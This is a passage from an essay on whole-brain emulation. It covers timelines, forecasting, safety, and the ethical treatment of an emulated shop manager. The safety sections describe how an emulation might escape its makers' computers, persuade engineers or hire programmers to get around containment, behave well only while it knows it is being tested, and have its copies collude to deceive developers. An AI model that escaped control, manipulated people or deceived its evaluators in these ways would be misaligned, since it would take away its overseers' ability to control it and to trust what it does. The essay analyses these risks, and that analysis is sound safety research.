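- Technicians or robots cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of a cubic millimetre each. Every block then needs four to five days to set in gel, swell and take up its stains. They can treat many blocks at once, but the chemical preparation still can't take less than several weeks overall.
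- Imaging takes a year with about 16,000 microscopes, or three months with four times as many. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year, so someone would have to build the factories first.
- Neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before anyone can use them to study how synapses change.
- The makers would want to test the whole process on mice before they risked a human brain. Even at an optimistic two months per attempt, several attempts would take most of a year.

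The slowest step may be checking that the model behaves properly over long periods. A fast computer can simulate a year of an emulated mouse's life in a few weeks, but researchers still need a year to observe the living mouse that the emulation has to match.

For similar reasons, Schons doubts that AI will transform his timetable. The work has dozens of stages that depend on one another, and any of them can fail. It relies heavily on people who have spent years preparing tissue, and the equipment is expensive. He adds that a discovery could make the job bigger, for example by showing that accurate models need hundreds of different molecular labels instead of a few.

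Suppose that emulating a human brain would take 20 years, 8 on software and analysis and 12 on laboratory work. An AI that did all the software and analysis instantly would cut the total to 12 years, and no improvement in its programming could reduce it further. To go faster, the makers would need more microscopes and robots, or a method that didn't use them.

AI that programs could also delay emulation by removing a reason to fund it. In Hanson's scenario, investors fund the first emulations because they expect to sell the emulations' labour. If trained AI already does office work for a tiny fraction of $40,000 an hour, those investors have little to gain. The money would have to come from people who specifically want a human mind, such as medical researchers or people who hope to live on after their bodies die. None of the forecasts above accounts for this effect, which could easily outweigh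 a few months saved on tracing.

### Three dates instead of one

A single date for "human-level AI" works only if the abilities that matter all arrive together. They wouldn't in an emulation of the shop manager, and they haven't in trained AI. Forecasters could avoid much of the confusion by giving three dates:

- when an AI first matches an average person across the full range of what people can do, including learning from experience
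- when an AI can first do AI research without people directing the work
- when an AI first surpasses the most intelligent human

The third date can't come before the first, since anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human is also more intelligent than the average one. The second can come at any point in the order. If someone emulated the shop manager before any AI could do research, the first date would come before the second. With trained AI, the second may well come before the first, because a system could be an excellent researcher and still be unable to learn a new job the way a shop assistant does. The second could even come last, if engineers used trial and error to raise the intelligence of an emulation that had never taken an interest in computers.

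Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to match the average person in 2045. The first expects this to happen through emulation, with no AI doing AI research until 2060. The second expects trained AI to do AI research by 2030 and then take another 15 years to match people at everything else. They would give the same answer to a survey that covered only human-level AI, but the first expects human researchers to remain in charge of progress until 2060, while the second expects them to lose that role within a few years.

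For anyone worried about an intelligence explosion, the second date matters more. Sarma and colleagues reach a similar view without considering emulation. They say the most relevant early sign of rapid gains in capability is how much AI speeds up AI research, and they track this separately from reasoning ability and economic usefulness. They suggest that planners should rethink their longer timelines if AI does more than half of AI research or completes several-week software projects on its own.

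If AI did half the work, the half left to people would still limit the pace. The date that matters for Good's argument is when people are no longer needed for that half. AI companies are in a much better position than outsiders to see that coming, because most of the evidence is in their own records.

The other two dates also need clearer tests. For the first, forecasters would have to say whether the AI needs a body and how they would judge one that programs brilliantly but forgets everything overnight. A test for the third is harder to define, because "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" suggests that all minds can be placed on one scale. Shanahan (2012) used Chalmers's term "AI+" but deliberately relied less on such a scale, and described a successor of significantly greater cognitive sophistication. This description is closer to how trained AI has developed, but forecasters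 would find it difficult to agree on whether it had been met.

Under definitions like these, the shop manager's emulation would settle the first question the day it started running, provided it could learn and had a good enough body. The forecasts for the other two dates should hardly change, except that researchers would have a working brain to study.

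## What this means for safety

The shop manager's emulation cannot rewrite its own software or write a more capable successor, so it could not start an intelligence explosion by itself. But its owners could misuse it, and it could get other people to do what it can't.

### What the missing skill prevents

To escape from its makers' computers, the emulation would have to find a security flaw, write a program to exploit it, move about 2 petabytes of data to another site, and take over some 20,000 chips there. The shop manager could not find the flaw or write the program. Even a programmer would struggle with the rest, since sending 2 petabytes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second takes more than 18 days. An emulation's size therefore makes escape harder no matter whose brain it copies, at least until memory becomes much cheaper.

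An emulation that cannot program could still persuade people. The shop manager has spent years getting staff to work late and suppliers to deliver early, and her emulation would be just as good at it. It might convince a sympathetic engineer that it was suffering and ask for help. With ordinary internet access, it could also hire a programmer or describe what it wanted to an AI system that writes code. It would be a poor judge of the code, but it could still get a lot done. Its inability to program therefore protects people only if its owners also control whom and what it can contact.

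The owners are also a danger, because they can copy the emulation, speed it up or alter it without its consent. For now, the cost limits them. The 2026 memo behind the $40,000-an-hour estimate uses a forecast that the world will have the equivalent of 100 million H100 chips by the end of 2027. All of those chips could run 5,000 emulations, and 1% of them could run 50. At five times human speed, those 50 would do the thinking of 250 shop managers, which would pose little threat to a country. Anyone who wanted thousands of workers for fraud or propaganda could get them far more cheaply from trained AI.

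### How long it would last

If the emulation can learn, its lack of training might protect people only for the 50 days or so that a programming course takes. The shop manager's limited aptitude would protect them for longer, because her emulation might never become capable of AI research.

A frozen emulation would never learn to program, but it would be useless for most work. The owners could instead let the emulation learn during the day and restore a saved file every night. This would keep it unskilled at programming for as long as they liked, but it would never get better at its job either. An owner under pressure to make money would probably stop restoring the file.

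Gradual learning is harder to notice than a formal programming course. An emulation that kept a company's accounts might start with spreadsheet formulas, move on to short scripts that save it time, and be writing useful programs a year later without anyone having decided to teach it.

An emulation's inability to program would protect people most if no other machine could program. Trained AI already can, so an emulation built now would add no new danger of this kind, and its inability to program would not reduce the existing danger.

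### Starting with human values

If the emulation does become more capable, safety depends largely on what it wants. Eth (2017) argues in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* that a correctly built emulation would generally be safe even with little work on safety, because it would start with compassion and other human values, as far as the original person had them. The designers of an AI built from scratch would have to find a way to give it chosen values, and then specify things like fairness and happiness in terms it could use.

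Eth adds that psychologists and psychiatrists already know how to look for antisocial tendencies in people. If an emulation were dangerous anyway, he thinks the messiness of the brain would limit how fast anyone could make the emulation more intelligent, which would give people more time to stop it. He also points out that none of the more than 7 billion beings of human intelligence who already exist has taken over the world.

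Another argument for emulations is that their abilities would be harder to separate from their character. A company in a hurry can release a trained AI that works well but whose goals nobody has checked properly. But an emulation accurate enough to run a shop as its manager did would probably have most of her motives too. The emulation's makers could also ask people who had known her for decades whether she was honest, whereas a new AI model has no such history.

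Plenty of people are not good, and many who seem good have never had much power. Someone who is honest with a shop's till may not stay honest when she commands a thousand copies of herself. Some supporters of emulation suggest copying a large and varied group of people, so that the decent members can restrain the others. Copies of a single person couldn't do this, because they would share the same faults.

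Eth expects the first emulations to be more ethical than average, because few people would choose to copy someone much less ethical than themselves. But he admits that this may not last. In the economy Hanson describes, employers choose emulations for profit. Hanson expects these emulations to be unusually patient, law-abiding and trustworthy, which would help safety. But he also expects their economy to be far more competitive than ours, which might tempt firms to skip safety work.

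A flawed model might also change the person's character. Eth thinks small mistakes may be tolerable because the brain copes well with small disturbances. The 2026 memo supports this view for moment-to-moment thinking, since people who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak. It expresses much less confidence that small mistakes are tolerable in the rules by which the brain changes. Common antidepressants alter how people process emotions, and some sedatives stop them from forming memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might pass every interview in its first week but gradually develop a different character.

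Even a perfect copy would be in a situation no human has ever been in. The shop manager's emulation would know that a company owned it, that the company could delete it, and that other copies existed. It might experience five years for every year its family lived. The manager's past behaviour shows how she treated customers and staff, but not how she would react to this situation. Her emulation could also behave well during tests just because it knew they were tests.

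The memo adds that developers can see more of what happens inside a language model than inside an emulation, and will have tested the language model far more. Researchers could in principle record every neuron in an emulation, but they would understand little of what they recorded, so they would have to rely mainly on what is generally known about people. That knowledge is good evidence about how the emulation would behave in its first few weeks, doing work much like its old job, but weak evidence about how it would behave after ten years alone with a great deal of power.

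### Emulations as alignment researchers

Some people hope that emulations could make other AI safer by doing alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people want them to. Eth argues that copies of particularly intelligent and ethical people would be ideal for this. He draws on Hanson's estimate that emulations might typically think about 1,000 times faster than humans. At that speed, a team could do a thousand years of thinking in one year, though today's chips might allow only a fivefold speed-up.

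An emulated shop manager who cannot program could not join an AI safety research team, because finding out why an AI system misbehaves requires reading its software, writing tests and training altered versions. Building more powerful AI takes the same skills, so an emulation that had them could speed up both kinds of work. It would also be much better than the shop manager at finding security flaws or interfering with its own files. Its makers therefore can't use it for this research and also rely on its inability to program to keep it safe.

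Developers could let an emulated researcher communicate only through text and have living engineers inspect and run its programs. But the research would then move at the engineers' pace, which would remove most of the benefit of a fast emulation. Having copies of one researcher check each other's work would be a weak safeguard, because if one copy wanted to deceive the developers, the others might too.

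One job in alignment research that needs no programming is judging AI systems' answers. Developers often train the systems on people's judgements, and Eth suggests that fast emulations could provide many more of these in the same time. The shop manager could tell whether an answer was kind or fair as well as most people. But at five times human speed, each hour of her emulation's experience would cost $8,000, which is 400 times the cost of a living person paid $20 an hour. A thousand copies of her would also mostly repeat the same opinions, so developers would lose the useful disagreement they would get from a thousand living people.

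Eth also discusses a proposal to connect AI directly to a human nervous system, so that the person supplies the wishes and the AI carries them out. An AI would be easier to connect to an emulated brain than to a living one, and the emulation might think fast enough to keep up. The shop manager's emulation could fill this role without any training. However, the combined system could program, so her inability to program would no longer protect anyone, and people would have to trust her values completely.

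A more modest idea is to study an emulation as a working example of human values. According to the memo, this is probably unnecessary. Language models have already learned a lot about human values from human writing, and researchers can interview living people without the fatal brain scan that emulation would require.

### Whether they would arrive in time

The memo's main objection to all these plans is that emulations would probably come after AGI and cost far too much to compete with it. According to the memo, funding emulation now might help only if AI became capable enough to finish the remaining research, governments halted its further development, and the halt lasted just long enough for emulations to arrive.

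If the halt were very stable, emulations would arrive in time anyway. If it were very unstable, it would collapse before they were ready. Money spent now makes a difference only if the halt would have collapsed in the short period by which that money brings emulation forward. Suppose that the halt has the same chance h of collapsing each month, that emulation takes T months, and that the money saves Δ months:

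chance that the money makes the difference ≈ h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This chance is highest when h = 1/T, that is, when the halt lasts on average as long as the work takes. The memo estimates that the work would take 12 months and that $100 million spent now would save 0.3 months. The chance is then at most 0.9%, and the memo uses 0.3% because the halt is unlikely to be of exactly the right length. It puts the chance of such a halt, in a world where emulations would be useful, at 1%. It also assumes that having emulations in time would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points:

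0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 3 in a million

Every number in this calculation is a guess. If such a halt were ten times as likely, and the same money saved ten times as much time, the result would be about 300 in a million. The benefit also depends on copying people who can do something useful during the halt. For an emulation of the shop manager, the estimate of ten percentage points would drop to close to zero, unless researchers learned something important by studying it.

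### One dangerous transition or two

Emulation coming first would not necessarily be good for safety. According to Eth, Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that AI designed from scratch will eventually be more powerful than any emulation, because the brain's structure limits what an emulation can do. People will therefore face a dangerous transition to designed AI at some point. If emulations come first, people face the risks of emulation as well as those of that transition, whereas if designed AI comes first and goes well, the dangerous part is over.

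Eth accepts that designed AI would be more powerful, but he thinks emulations could make its arrival safer. A simple formula shows how much safer they would have to make it. Let a be the chance that the arrival of emulations causes a catastrophe. Let b be the chance that designed AI causes one if people face it without emulations, and b′ the chance if they have emulations to help. It is better for emulations to come first if

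(1 − a) × (1 − b′) > 1 − b

Suppose that a is 5% and b is 20%. For two transitions to be safer than one, the emulations would have to reduce the risk from designed AI from 20% to below about 15.8%. A group of fast, careful alignment researchers might manage that. The shop manager's emulation couldn't, so b′ would stay at about 20%. Her lack of skill might reduce a to 1%, but two transitions would still be slightly riskier than one.

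### The risk from partial success

An attempt to build an emulation may also produce brain-inspired AI first. Eth agrees with Bostrom that brain-inspired AI would be the least safe of the three routes. It would be messier than AI designed from scratch, so giving it chosen values would be harder. It would also lack the compassion a copied person might have. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* notes that an AI based on only a few insights from the brain might be very unlike a human.

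Eth draws the relationship between an AI's safety and its similarity to a brain as a J-shaped curve. As AI becomes more like a brain, it first becomes less safe, because it is harder to understand and control. It becomes safer again only when it is very close to a particular human brain, because it then includes that person's values.

This possibility weakens the case for emulation. Suppose the attempt has a 30% chance of producing brain-inspired AI first, and that this would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe. If we keep the other numbers the same and ignore any later transition after brain-inspired AI, emulations would have to reduce the risk from designed AI to below about 6.8% instead of 15.8%. The numbers are invented, but even a moderate chance of ending up with brain-inspired AI can cancel most of the benefit Eth expects.

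Eth supports emulation research only if it doesn't make brain-inspired AI more likely to come first. He recommends developing nanoscale probes that could record what happens inside cells throughout a living brain, because he thinks an emulation would need such recordings, while brain-inspired AI might not. But the probes would also teach researchers general principles about the brain, which could help brain-inspired AI too. Eth's response depends heavily on a guess that emulation and brain-inspired AI would probably arrive close together, in which case a small push could change which came first.

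### Is emulation research harmful?

In 2026, one writer on AI risk argued online that research aimed at emulation does more harm than good by default, even though a finished human emulation would be very valuable. Some parts of the brain are much easier to model than others, so researchers will have many partial models long before they can emulate a whole person. AI companies will be interested in any partial model that captures something important about human intelligence. They can combine it with machine learning and make it more powerful, without waiting for the parts that would make it humane. On this view, a project is dangerous when it has solved anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problem, and becomes beneficial only when it is nearly complete.

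The argument also applies when modellers can't measure how some part of the brain works and train a program to fill the gap, which is a common shortcut. The program may do the job, but not necessarily the way a brain does. The more gaps modellers fill this way, the more capable the result might become without becoming more human.

The writer considers some ways to avoid the danger and finds them unconvincing. A secret project would need too many people for too many years to prevent leaks. A project that copied a brain without learning anything about it would probably fail. A team could leave out the slow processes by which neurons learn, which may be the most dangerous part to reveal, but the emulation would then behave like the person for only a minute or so. The writer thinks it would be about as useful as existing language models.

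One of several people who replied largely agreed about projects that aim at a complete emulation but defended wiring maps. A map shows the brain at one moment, so it may reveal what an animal knows without revealing how the animal learns. Neuroscientists have already published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, where most of the learning happens, so a complete map might add little there. It could add much more about the regions that produce innate drives, including whatever makes people care about each other. These regions contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and at the current rate of about ten a year, researchers would need centuries to describe them all carefully. Knowing how these drives work might help people design AI that cares about humans.

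The writer answered that AI safety researchers have often accepted a little progress towards dangerous AI in return for progress on safety, and that the results have been bad. Anyone proposing a similar exchange should therefore have to meet a high standard of proof. The defender of wiring maps agreed that the standard should be high, but said people still have to judge each project by what it would reveal.

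Another reply was that AI companies are progressing rapidly anyway, so a few ideas from brain research would hardly matter. The writer pointed out that this conflicts with the reason for wanting emulations. If a human emulation could help because it had an ability that AI still lacked, the research must have put that ability into a computer, where AI companies could use it. Ideas from brain research would be even more dangerous if governments halted AI development, because they might be the only source of progress.

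The 2026 memo offers some reassurance. It estimates that neuroscience contributes about 3% of progress in AI, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant kinds of neuroscience. Together these imply a speed-up of 0.21%, or less than a day for each year until AGI. But the 3% rests largely on the history of AI, and the memo plausibly explains that history by saying neuroscientists have not yet understood enough for AI companies to borrow much. Past experience can't show what would happen if neuroscientists came to understand more. The small estimate is therefore more convincing for the next $100 million than for a project that comes close to success.

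This danger does not depend on whose brain the makers intend to copy. A team emulating the shop manager would have to solve the same problems as one emulating a leading programmer, and could reveal the same ideas on the way. Her inability to program would protect people only after this danger had passed.

### Harm to the emulation

An emulation may also need protection from people. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that the usual ways of making AI safe could seriously wrong an AI that has moral interests. They imagine a company that builds an emulation called Emma from the averaged brain scans of thousands of people. Its engineers let Emma believe she has escaped, watch what she does, and then erase her memory and adjust her mind if they don't like it. Before she does office work, they restore her to a state in which she thinks she has just come back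 from a holiday.

Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in Emma's treatment. All of them could also happen to the shop manager's emulation.

| Wrong | How it might happen to the shop manager's emulation |
|---|---|
| Creation | A company creates it for profit, knowing what the tests will put it through |
| Destruction | The company deletes a copy that has lived for months |
| Suffering | Engineers tell it that its husband has died, to see how it reacts |
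| Deception | They pretend to have released it |
| Brainwashing | They remove its belief that it deserves time off |
| Surveillance | They record all its brain activity without telling it |
| Exploitation | It works without pay and cannot look for another employer |
| Confinement | It cannot leave the company's computers |
| Stunting | The company stops it from learning to program |
| Disenfranchisement | It cannot vote, own property or sign a contract |

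Stunting makes the safety argument uncomfortable. Copying the shop manager without teaching her to program takes nothing from her. But if her emulation later wants to learn, and the company resets its memory every night to prevent this, the company is responsible for its ignorance. The longer people rely on the emulation's inability to program for safety, the more they have to interfere with it.

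The company might say that Emma's life is good on the whole. Bradley and Saad reply that pleasures don't cancel a wrong, just as a past favour to a colleague doesn't excuse stealing from her. A happy life for one copy does nothing for a copy the company has deleted. The company might instead say that a less scrupulous competitor would otherwise do the same thing first. But if every company reasons this way, they create the race they fear.

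Consent is more promising for the shop manager than for Emma. The company shapes Emma's mind before she can agree to anything, so her later agreement means little. The shop manager could agree before the scan, when nobody had tampered with her mind. However, she couldn't know in detail what she was agreeing to if the tests depended on deceiving her. Her emulation might also change its mind, and the company could then delete it and start again from a file saved before it objected.

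Nobody can be sure that an emulation would be conscious, but Bradley and Saad think a probability of 50% or more is reasonable. They argue that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would be enough to require a justification for what happens to her, partly because of its scale. In one stage of testing, she lives through about 10 million years in less than two calendar years. On the 2026 estimates of running costs, this would cost about $700 trillion, so nobody could do it with today's hardware. But they don't present Emma as a forecast, and a company could commit most of the ten wrongs against a single copy in a week.

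Some of the harm would come before any human emulation existed. Bradley and Saad, citing Sandberg's work on the ethics of brain emulation, note that the research may require experiments that cause living animals to suffer.

### Stolen copies

A thief who copied the shop manager's file would leave the original where it was, so the theft might go unnoticed. At first, few thieves could run the file, because it would need a huge number of chips. But the file wouldn't go out of date, so someone could keep it for twenty years until the hardware was cheap.

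Her inability to program would give her little protection, since a thief might want her memories. He could question a copy about her family, her employer's safe or her bank, and restore the file whenever she refused to answer. The restored copy would not remember his earlier attempts, so he could use what he had learned from them against her. He could also run her out of cruelty or curiosity. Bradley and Saad expect that some users of a widely sold emulation would be sadistic or indifferent to its welfare, and that licence agreements could not stop all of them.

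### What she could do to protect herself

The shop manager would have the most power before the scan, when the makers still needed her agreement. She could ask for a written limit on the number of copies, a ban on certain experiments, regular contact with her family, and a right for any copy to stop work. She would need a lawyer for this, but no technical skill. But she would be dead when the agreement took effect, and a court might not let her emulation sue. She could name living people to act for it, with a right to inspect the company's records and speak to each copy alone.

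She could also insist that the company encrypt the file and divide the key among several independent trustees, so that nobody could start a copy without them. This would protect fairly well against theft of the stored file. It would protect less well against the company, because an ordinary computer has to decrypt the data to run the emulation, and whoever controls the computer could then make an unprotected copy. The trustees would therefore have to watch the hardware too, which is easier while an emulation needs 20,000 chips than it would be if the hardware fitted in a cupboard.

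Once it was running, the emulation could complain as an employee would, by refusing to work, appealing to its managers' consciences, or asking for help from anyone it was allowed to talk to. The shop manager might be good at this, but her emulation couldn't know whether the company had altered it, how many copies existed, or whether it had made the same complaint the day before and lost the memory. An emulated programmer would be only slightly better off, because the company would also control what appeared on its screen.

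The company might appoint a welfare officer to look after the emulation's interests. Bradley and Saad think such representation may be necessary but would be far from enough, because one company can't protect an emulation from its customers or from other countries' laws. If the shop manager couldn't find trustees she trusted, or a country whose courts would listen to them, her safest choice would be to refuse the scan.
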